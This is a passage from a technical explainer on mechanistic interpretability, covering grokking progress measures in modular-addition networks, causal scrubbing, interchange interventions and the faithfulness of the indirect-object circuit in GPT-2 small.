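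Yip and colleagues checked this kind of account in transformers trained on addition modulo 59, with the attention fixed at one half for each number. They treated the sum over neurons as an approximation to the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the area would be exactly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the network they studied most closely, the actual sum differed from the ideal area by 3 to 5%.

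They also derived limits on this error from the weights alone, without running the MLP on every pair. The limits were loose, at 48 to 70% of the size of the ideal area, but any limit below 100% means that the formula gives information about the layer that a list of its outputs does not. The account fit some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency going in as coming out. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies.

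The account of how the MLP multiplies at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 in the original network is still an inference from related networks. He and colleagues left attention out of theirs, and Yip and colleagues held it fixed. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with fixed attention tend to learn a different algorithm on the same circles.

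## Measuring the rule and the memorized cases during training

Accuracy curves alone can't show whether a grokking network forms its rule slowly or finds it by chance just before held-out accuracy jumps. Once researchers know the finished algorithm, they can check how much of it was already present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They do this with progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly during training, ahead of a sudden change in behaviour.

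### Hidden progress on parity problems

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea using a problem called sparse parity. In one version, the input is a string of 50 bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which three bits matter, out of 19,600 possible sets. A network that relies on two of the right bits and one wrong one does no better than guessing. The error typically stays flat for a long time and then drops steeply.

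The timing of the runs doesn't fit a random search, even though this looks like one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which random examples it received.

Barak and colleagues proved that in some simple networks, the average training update over enough examples is slightly larger for the weights on the relevant bits than for the other weights. Training can therefore strengthen those weights gradually, long before the network's answers improve.

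"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning: SGD Learns Parities Near the Computational Limit" defines a progress measure as a number that depends on the network's current weights and predicts how long training will take to succeed. One of its examples is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which grew gradually while the loss was flat.

Most of these experiments used new random examples at every step, so the network gained nothing by memorizing them. A network that groks memorizes its training examples before it learns the rule, so Nanda and colleagues used one measure for the rule and another for the memorized cases.

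### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures use the key frequencies, the five wave frequencies with which the finished network adds numbers as rotations. For any saved copy of the network, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 input pairs and record its 113 scores for each. Every candidate answer now has a 113 × 113 grid of scores, with one cell for each pair.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each grid. This rewrites the grid as a sum of 12,769 terms: a constant, and waves that depend on a, on b or on both.
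3. For restricted loss, keep only the constant and the 20 terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. These are four products, such as cos(wa)cos(wb), for each of the five frequencies. For excluded loss, delete the key-frequency terms and keep everything else.
4. Turn the remaining terms back into scores and compute the loss.

Restricted loss is low when the rule alone is strong enough to give the right answers, and excluded loss is low when the network can answer correctly without the rule. This interpretation assumes that memorized cases follow no wave pattern, so that their contribution to the scores is spread thinly over all the terms. If the spread were even, deleting 20 of the 12,769 terms would remove about 0.16% of that contribution.

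Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training pairs because those are the only pairs the network can have memorized. On held-out pairs, excluded loss would be high throughout training, because early on the network hasn't learned the rule, and later the calculation removes it.

| | Low excluded loss | High excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High restricted loss | Memorized cases without a working rule | Neither, or each too weak to work alone |
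| Low restricted loss | A working rule and memorized cases | A working rule without usable memorized cases |

The ordinary training loss distinguishes the two possibilities in the top right cell. An untrained network has a high training loss, but a network whose rule and memorized cases are each insufficient alone can have a low one, because their scores add up.

In the finished network, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper gives the number of terms kept in this test as 40, not 20.) In four more runs from different starting weights, the same operation lowered the loss from just over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the key frequencies instead raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than blind guessing.

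The network improves when we delete most of the terms in its scores. The deleted terms contain small errors, which raise the loss even if they help as often as they hurt. When the loss is this small, each wrong answer adds about e⁻ᵈ to it, where d is the right answer's lead over that wrong answer. An error that cuts the lead by 2 multiplies this amount by 7.4, and one that increases the lead by 2 divides it by 7.4. If the two are equally common, the average is about 3.8 times what it would be without errors. Errors of roughly this size would account for the improvement.

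### The three phases of grokking

Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities besides the losses. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the embedding and the output map use the different frequencies. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong, and about 0.91 if five are equally strong and the rest are absent. The sum of the squared weights measures how large the weights are overall.

The main training run divides into three phases. In the memorization phase, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was learning its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Restricted loss and held-out loss stayed high, and the Gini coefficient changed little.

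They call the phase from epoch 1,400 to 9,400 circuit formation. Training loss and held-out loss both stayed flat, but other measures changed. Excluded loss rose, which means the network got worse at answering its training pairs without the key frequencies. Restricted loss began to fall, and the squared weights fell smoothly. Training loss stayed low because the network relied more on the rule as the memorized cases became weaker.

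During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, held-out loss suddenly dropped. Excluded loss levelled off, restricted loss kept falling, and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. The Gini coefficient rose sharply as the network concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute these changes to weight decay removing the remaining memorized cases, which the network no longer needed.

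When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in saved copies of the network, accuracy improved earlier than it did in the intact network. So the rule was in place before the intact network's held-out accuracy jumped. The memorized cases hid it, because the weights that store them also add noise to the scores on held-out pairs.

However, restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, and the curve bent at about the time of the jump. The jump therefore came while the rule was still getting stronger and the memorized cases were fading.

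In a control run without weight decay, the network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, so long training alone probably does not raise excluded loss. The four additional runs with weight decay all went through the same three phases and finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### What the measures depend on

Nanda and colleagues chose the frequencies by analysing the finished network, then applied the measures to copies saved earlier in training. Someone watching the run at epoch 2,000 would not have known which frequencies to follow, since they differ between runs. A partial solution is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This method doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but it still requires knowing that the rule is made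 of waves.

The assumption that memorized cases are spread across frequencies matters mostly for excluded loss. A network can't get a low restricted loss on held-out pairs by memorizing, because those pairs weren't in its training data. But excluded loss could rise either because the memorized cases have faded or because the network now stores them partly at the key frequencies, where the calculation deletes them along with the rule.

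The Gini coefficient also depends on how the network was trained. For some networks, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Those that generalized got over 99% of held-out pairs right, yet the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were 0.19 to 0.26. One-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the pairs had values from 0.62 to 0.80. A low Gini coefficient is therefore not good evidence that a network has no rule.

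The measures may also give much less warning on other tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to networks that decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. They studied runs in which the network took at least 5,000 epochs after fitting the training pairs to reach 60% test accuracy (guessing gives 50%). In these runs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

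The size of the weights was little use as an early sign on this task either. It stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value and began a sustained decline only around when test loss improved. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, likewise notes that the weights typically shrink at or after the jump. But in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the weights had already been shrinking for about 8,000 epochs when the jump came.

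Restricted and excluded loss change before the jump, and more smoothly than accuracy does, but even on modular addition they don't predict how much training time remains until it. Barak and colleagues' original definition of a progress measure included that prediction. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting the jump.

### Measures that do not require the algorithm

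Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose measures that researchers can compute without first working out what the network does. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switches off random neurons in a small network trained on modular arithmetic and records how much test accuracy varies. The variation rises before the network generalizes and falls rapidly when it does. *ILDR* measures how cleanly the activations for different answers separate.

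Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looks for early signs of grokking in the shape of the loss surface, which describes how the loss changes with the weights. The experiments go beyond arithmetic to a transformer that learned to track the depth of nested brackets from just 50 examples. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, Xu found that blocking weight changes outside the main direction of training prevented grokking. Increasing the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner, so curvature may be a sign of grokking without being enough to cause it.

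In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network into its last layer and the layers before it. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of activations, called its representation, and the last layer turns the representation into scores. To test the two parts separately, they train a new last layer on the same representations and compare its accuracy with the network's own. They also measure how far they can randomly compress the representations before a linear classifier can no longer tell the answers apart.

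In modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations, these measures showed that the representation improved gradually before the jump, while the last layer remained biased towards the training data. This agrees with the evidence from restricted loss, but these measures require no knowledge of waves.

Chou and colleagues also re-examined a case of grokking on images of handwritten digits that Liu and colleagues had reported. They concluded that an unusual training set-up had made the representation worse early on, which produced the apparent delay in generalization. Their measures can therefore distinguish between causes of late generalization, but they can't identify the algorithm, because a collection of heuristics could also make the representations of different answers easier to separate.

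Some plausible measures change too late to give a warning. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it uses. We might expect this rank to fall when a compact rule replaces many memorized cases. But at the jump it was almost the same in two MLPs, about 48 in one and about 46 in another that only partly generalized. The rank fell to about 12 in the first MLP only with much longer training, and it stayed near 42 in the second.

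The size of this delay depends on the network's design. In a transformer, adding LayerNorm, a common step that rescales activations, reduced the share of compression completed before the jump from 87% to 25%. Truong contrasts effective rank with Sivasankar's measure of Fourier structure, which reached its final level on average about 1,700 steps before the jump. The same network can therefore appear to change before or after it generalizes, depending on what we measure.

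Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and continued training to see how the change affected when the network generalized. In one run of the odd-and-even task, changes made early in the plateau had no consistent effect on the timing. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalize earlier, and larger decreases made it generalize later. Test accuracy was still at chance at that point and did not reach 95% until about epoch 9,600.

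The later disturbances changed the time at which the network generalized, but had less effect on which solution it reached. Lin and Wang checked this by moving in a straight line between the weights of a disturbed and an undisturbed network with the same test accuracy. For late disturbances, the test loss hardly rose along the way. This suggests that training had largely settled on a solution thousands of epochs before any sign of it appeared in restricted loss.

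The same shift towards an ordered response appeared across 70 runs of three tasks, including modular addition. But the 30 runs of the odd-and-even task came from a pool of 1,000, only 105 of which had a long enough plateau, a sharp enough jump and high final accuracy. The method also can't give advance warning in its present form, because researchers have to train the disturbed networks until they generalize before comparing the timings.

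Barez and colleagues point out that almost all evidence for early warnings comes from completed runs, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large language model training. They do describe internal changes in language models that precede new abilities. For example, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly. Since those circuits retrieve stored facts, gradual internal progress before a sudden improvement is not by itself evidence that a network is learning a general rule.

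## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal activations

Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 5, and we suspect that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. We can test this by moving an internal state from one run into another. The pairs (1, 2) and (4, 4) both add up to 3 modulo 5. So if we run the network on (1, 2, 1) but replace the state that should hold the first sum with the one from a run on (4, 4, 0), the answer should still be 4.

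A network that looks up whole triples, with a separate hidden unit for each, would fail this test. Its hidden state for (4, 4, 0) has one active unit, which stores the answer 3, so the network would answer 3 after the swap.

But a network that uses a lookup table can also pass this test if it carries both numbers of the pair forward unchanged and then looks up the answer for the whole triple. After the swap, it looks up (4, 4, 1), and the stored answer is again 4. It passes every swap of this kind without ever adding the first two numbers. To rule out such a network, we need evidence that the state no longer distinguishes (1, 2) from (4, 4), or a test that makes finer swaps.

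### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) turned this kind of swap into a general procedure. In the paper, a hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping that pairs each step of the algorithm with one component of the network. The mapping doesn't specify how a component encodes its value. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired component is unimportant.

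For the addition example, the procedure goes like this:

1. Pick a random reference input, such as (1, 2, 1), whose right answer is 4.
2. Start at the output and consider each component that feeds into it. For the one that should hold the first sum, pick a random input with the same sum, such as (4, 4, 0). For the one that should carry the third number, pick a random input with the same third number, such as (0, 2, 1). For the unimportant components, pick any input at all, such as (3, 0, 2).
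3. Move one step back and do the same for each input just picked. The component for the first sum now stands in for (4, 4, 0), so it can take its first number from any input that begins with 4 and its second number from any other input with 4 in second place.
4. On reaching the inputs, run the network forwards on this mixture and compute the loss against the reference answer, 4.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

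No part of the network needs to have seen (1, 2, 1), but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 4.

The procedure gives every path through the network its own input, even where two paths share a component. This can detect the network that carries the pair forward. Suppose it has one unit for each triple, and the hypothesis is that every unit depends on the pair only through its sum. Five pairs add up to 3, so five units can supply the answer when the third number is 1. The procedure independently gives each of these units one of the five pairs at random, and each unit responds only to the pair in its own triple. The chance that none responds is (4/5)⁵, so the network fails to answer about 33% of the time.

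Chan and colleagues use activations from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because they want to remove a component's information about the current input while leaving its activations otherwise normal. Zeros can also make an important component look unimportant. For example, a network trained with dropout might normally rely on one component but switch to a backup when that component outputs zero. An activation from another input would instead give the network wrong information and reveal that the component matters.

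The score for a hypothesis is the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network)

Here L_network is the intact network's loss, L_scrubbed is the average loss from the procedure, and L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the network's outputs to other inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one unrelated to how the network works should score about 0%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't literally a fraction of the behaviour explained.

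### A network that checks brackets

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and, reading from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work on the network, the researchers suspected that two attention heads checked the totals and a third checked the running count.

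| | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads check the totals, one the running count | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the first two also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The hypothesis that scored 88% was missing a condition. The heads that check the totals also respond to whether the string begins with an opening bracket, since a string that begins with a closing one can't be balanced. Adding this condition to the hypothesis halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The 88% score didn't clearly show the omission because strings that meet one condition often meet the other.

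They then added claims about where the heads get their information. One was that the two heads checking totals rely on a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening brackets. This version scored 88%. When they replaced that first-layer head's output with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%, so most of the 88% was not evidence for this claim.

The claims about the third head scored lower at first, at 77%, under the assumption that the first-layer head attends only to the current bracket and those to its right. The first-layer head also attends somewhat to earlier brackets, and allowing for this raised the score to 84%. All the detailed claims together scored 72%.

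Even the 72% score is less impressive than it sounds. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would give a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. The score looks high because it is measured against shuffled outputs, which are confidently wrong and so have a very large loss. Measured against the constant guess, the 93% hypothesis would score about 48% and the 72% one would score below zero. However, the scrubbed network is also very confident, so its loss exaggerates how often it errs. It classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

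### A language model that continues repeated text

The team's companion study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested a widely accepted account of how language models continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appears early in a passage and the model later reads "Mrs. Durs", it should predict "ley". In this account, a first-layer head attaches a record of the preceding token to each token. A second-layer head, called an induction head, then finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies the token it found.

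An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions and copies the values from the positions that match. In the standard account, each query and value depends only on the token at its own position, while each key depends only on the token one position earlier. The study tested these claims in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, on text where repetition was likely to help.

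The zero point here was the loss when the induction heads ran on a different text (0.213), not shuffled outputs. The intact model's loss was 0.160, so the scores measure how much of the induction heads' 0.053 contribution each hypothesis recovered.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
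| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave several first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describe some of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Add special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account of induction heads failed mainly in describing their queries. The heads used information beyond the current token, such as whether the two tokens before it also matched. Some first-layer heads attended to every copy of the current token, wherever it appeared, and averaging their attention over many texts hid this pattern.

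The hypothesis that scored 91% put no restriction on how several heads behave. The team replaced part of this freedom with the specific claim that three of the heads act almost as if they attended only to the current token, which lowered the score by five points. They recovered three points by adding that the head that normally attends to the previous token behaves differently around quotation marks, full stops and a few short words.

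These revisions made the account more accurate but less like the simple rule the team had set out to test. It is hard to know what score would be good enough. One team member later wrote in a comment that they had been wrong to think they knew what the share of loss explained means, though they would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. They suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with some further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later said that the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores.

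### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the answer. We can also make swaps that should change it, and check that it changes in the right way. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example with addition. A network adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9, and 4, 5 and 6 to get 15. If one of its hidden states holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying that state from the second run into the first replaces 1 + 3 with 4 + 5, so the answer should become 9 + 5 = 14.

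In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and in the network, then compares their answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers match. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly, because it may use a different algorithm.

The score also has to be compared with a baseline. In the modulo-5 example, swapping a state that has no effect would leave the answer unchanged, which would match the algorithm's prediction whenever the two pairs had the same sum. That happens one time in five, so even an irrelevant state would score about 20%.

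These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction* as a general foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's states has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. Several network states can correspond to one value of a variable, much as many arrangements of air molecules correspond to one temperature.

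Because of this flexibility, the network that carries both numbers of the pair forward satisfies the theory's criteria. If we group its 25 possible states by the five possible sums, every swap has the predicted effect. The algorithm correctly summarizes cause and effect in that network, even though a lookup table produces the answers. A high interchange score is therefore better evidence of a general algorithm when the swapped state is too small to hold the original inputs.

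### Searching for the state to swap

Researchers often don't know which part of a network holds a proposed variable. According to the Stanford post, the number of possible alignments between variables and network states is astronomically large. A variable may also be spread over many neurons that each help represent other things.

Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning which directions in the activations to swap. Suppose h is the list of activations at some point in the network, and v is a direction of length 1. The swap changes only the part of h that lies along v:

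h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

Training adjusts v, or several such directions at right angles to each other, so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the directions on swaps not used in training. The restriction to straight directions matters because unrestricted mappings can provably fit practically any algorithm to a network.

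In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a version of this search to compare rival algorithms in Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. They gave the model an amount of money and two bounds, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount lay between them. One algorithm checked the lower bound, then used the result to reach the answer. Another checked both bounds separately and combined the results. A third measured the distance from the midpoint of the range, and a fourth passed the whole range on as a single variable.

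The swaps could distinguish the four algorithms even though all four give the same answers, because each predicts different answers after its own variable changes. The two algorithms that check the bounds fitted Alpaca much better than the other two. The directions for the two yes-or-no checks also kept working when Wu, Geiger and colleagues changed the inputs and the instructions.

This is good evidence that Alpaca has internal states that work like the two checks. It doesn't show how the model determines that 5.49 is more than 3.20. That comparison could be a general procedure, a set of heuristics or partly a lookup table.

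### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so errors can cancel. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on half its inputs and 0.6 on the rest, and scrubbing swaps the two losses. The average is still 0.4, so the hypothesis scores 100% even though the loss has changed on every input. Chan and colleagues prefer averages because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and matching every output would mean explaining that noise. Interchange intervention accuracy avoids this problem by comparing answers on each input.

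Vague hypotheses also pass easily. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) describes one in which every component stores all the information it receives. This hypothesis permits no swaps, so the scrubbed network is identical to the intact one and gets a perfect score. To address this, Chan and colleagues recommend preferring more specific hypotheses, other things being equal. They also propose letting an opponent add whichever details to a hypothesis change the score most. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

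Causal scrubbing lets researchers redraw the network's graph in any way that preserves its outputs. This is a more awkward problem for telling rules from tables, because researchers could even replace the network with a table of its outputs and then explain the table. A draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, calls such rewrites "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". The team responds that the method checks whether a given explanation is faithful, and was never meant to guarantee that the explanation describes a mechanism. So a good score is evidence for an algorithm only if the graph still follows the network's actual parts.

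Jenner and colleagues compared both methods with a third, locally consistent abstractions, which checks each step of an explanation separately.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the researcher compares | Average loss | Final answers, one input at a time | The immediate result of each step |
| What can wrongly pass | The claim that everything matters | Invented steps that do not affect the answer | An account of only one of two duplicate mechanisms |
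| Effect of small early errors | Can grow at later steps | Can grow at later steps | Stay separate |

(Invented steps can pass causal scrubbing too. Whether an account that omits an exact duplicate is really wrong depends on what we want from an explanation.)

Each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. Causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in one run than the others can, which makes it stricter in some cases, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Jenner and colleagues give an example of how strict tests of final answers can be. If a network simulates a double pendulum with high-precision numbers, an explanation that uses the same equations at lower precision will eventually predict quite different positions. Tests of the final answer would reject this explanation, although the algorithm is the same.

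Tests on systems with known algorithms can show how often such failures matter. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built artificial graphs for this purpose in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. They found that causal scrubbing could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong a false one was, but that it also had limitations.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a search for a direction to swap may find one that changes the answer as predicted, but only because the swap activates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

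Three hidden units are enough to produce the effect. For an input x, let the units take the values (x, 0, x), and let the output be twice the second unit plus the third. The output is then always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Now we swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The states of the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the swap changes the second to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if the direction held x, even though the third unit, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

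An ordinary ablation does not expose the mistake. Setting the activation along v to zero changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero, so the direction looks both sufficient and necessary. However, swapping the first or the second unit alone has no effect, which suggests that something is wrong.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such directions in language models, both in a task that requires identifying which person a sentence refers to and in the recall of facts. They also presented a case in which swapping along a direction succeeded, where earlier analysis of the circuit had shown where to look. They asked for this kind of additional evidence before anyone concludes that a model uses a direction.

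Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition. They also attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply weakens the case for that definition, but the three-unit network still shows that correct answers after a swap are not enough. The swap sets the network's second unit to 2, a value that no input produces. Checking for such values would catch the error here, but it can't serve as a general test. Jenner and colleagues point out that swaps routinely combine states that never occur together, which can push later activations outside their normal range even when the explanation is right.

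## Checking a circuit on inputs it was not derived from

Researchers usually find a circuit by running swaps and ablations on a sample of similar prompts and keeping the components that affect the answer. A component that matters only for other prompts doesn't affect the answers in the sample, so they leave it out. The circuit may describe how the network handles the sample but miss part of its general method. Researchers can check this by testing the circuit on other inputs, just as they test a network on inputs held out of training.

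### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found what has become the most studied circuit in a language model. The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its task was to complete a sentence with the indirect object, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

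Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. This compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, probably because it also counts other words as wrong answers.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with a version containing three unrelated names. They copied one head's output from the second version into the first, along selected paths, and measured how far the lead fell. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. In their account, the heads carry out three steps:

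1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads use this record to steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

These steps would work for any two names, so they form a general algorithm for this kind of sentence. The name movers seem to copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues fed them individual names, the same name was among their five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

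The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the right answer's score and some backups that take over when the main name movers are missing. Its faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that it reproduces alone:

faithfulness = (S_circuit − S_ablated) / (S_full − S_ablated)

S_full is the intact network's score on the task, S_circuit is its score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and S_ablated is its score with everything ablated. Subtracting S_ablated matters when guessing earns a high score. On yes-or-no questions where the full network scores 100% and guessing scores 50%, a circuit that scores 75% has a faithfulness of 50%.

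In the indirect-object task, S_ablated should be close to zero, since a network with no information about the names should score them about equally. The formula then reduces to the circuit's lead divided by the model's. The circuit's average lead was 3.10, which gives a faithfulness of 87%.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a network has two duplicate mechanisms, a circuit containing only one of them could still score 100%. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results were close for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some where the leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead.

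### Prompts that break the rule

The three steps also imply that the model should have no answer when a prompt repeats both names, because removing the repeated names leaves none to choose. Wang and colleagues tested prompts like this. In one, John and Mary go to the store, a second sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then gives somebody a bottle of milk. The model's average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned John instead didn't reduce performance, so the model evidently relies on detecting repetition. But when both names were repeated, it still preferred the right name 77% of the time, which the three steps can't explain.

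In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on similar prompts. They first added "Mary was happy" to the original sentence, then added "Mary sat on a bench" as well.

| Mentions of the right name | Model's lead | Circuit's lead | Circuit's lead ÷ model's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
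| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. In the original prompts, only the subject's name was repeated, so only the paths from its second mention to the duplicate token heads had much effect. Wang and colleagues kept those paths and left out the equivalent paths from other words. When researchers run the circuit alone, they overwrite everything outside it with averages, so the duplicate token heads receive no information about the second "Mary". The heads can then mark only "John" as repeated, which lets the circuit identify "Mary" as the answer.

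The attention patterns support this explanation. In the intact model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John".

Nainani and colleagues then derived new circuits from the altered prompts. These kept the original 26 heads and 110 connections, and added 10 connections for prompts that mention the right name twice and 20 for prompts that mention it three times. The added connections carry information about the extra mentions. The new circuits reproduced about 77% and 79% of the model's lead, respectively.

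The original circuit thus had the right heads but lacked connections that its sample of prompts could not reveal. Its mismatch with the model on new prompts is evidence that the circuit was incomplete, not that the model uses a lookup table. The model may apply one procedure to all these prompts, including steps the researchers missed.

However, the model does not rely on the three-step rule alone. When both names were repeated, it did better if the right name came first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggest that an early head causes this by attending mainly to whichever name appeared first. If they are right, the model relies partly on a heuristic, since the order of the names doesn't determine who receives the drink.

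### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit with several reasonable variations on the original method, which had given a faithfulness of 87%.

| Change to the method | Effect on faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
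| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 89%. Averaging the separate percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

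Faithfulness also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's lead was close to zero on those prompts. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues think that some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections, they should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If researchers replace activations outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences, the averages preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't need the parts that work this out. It does need them if researchers use zeros instead.

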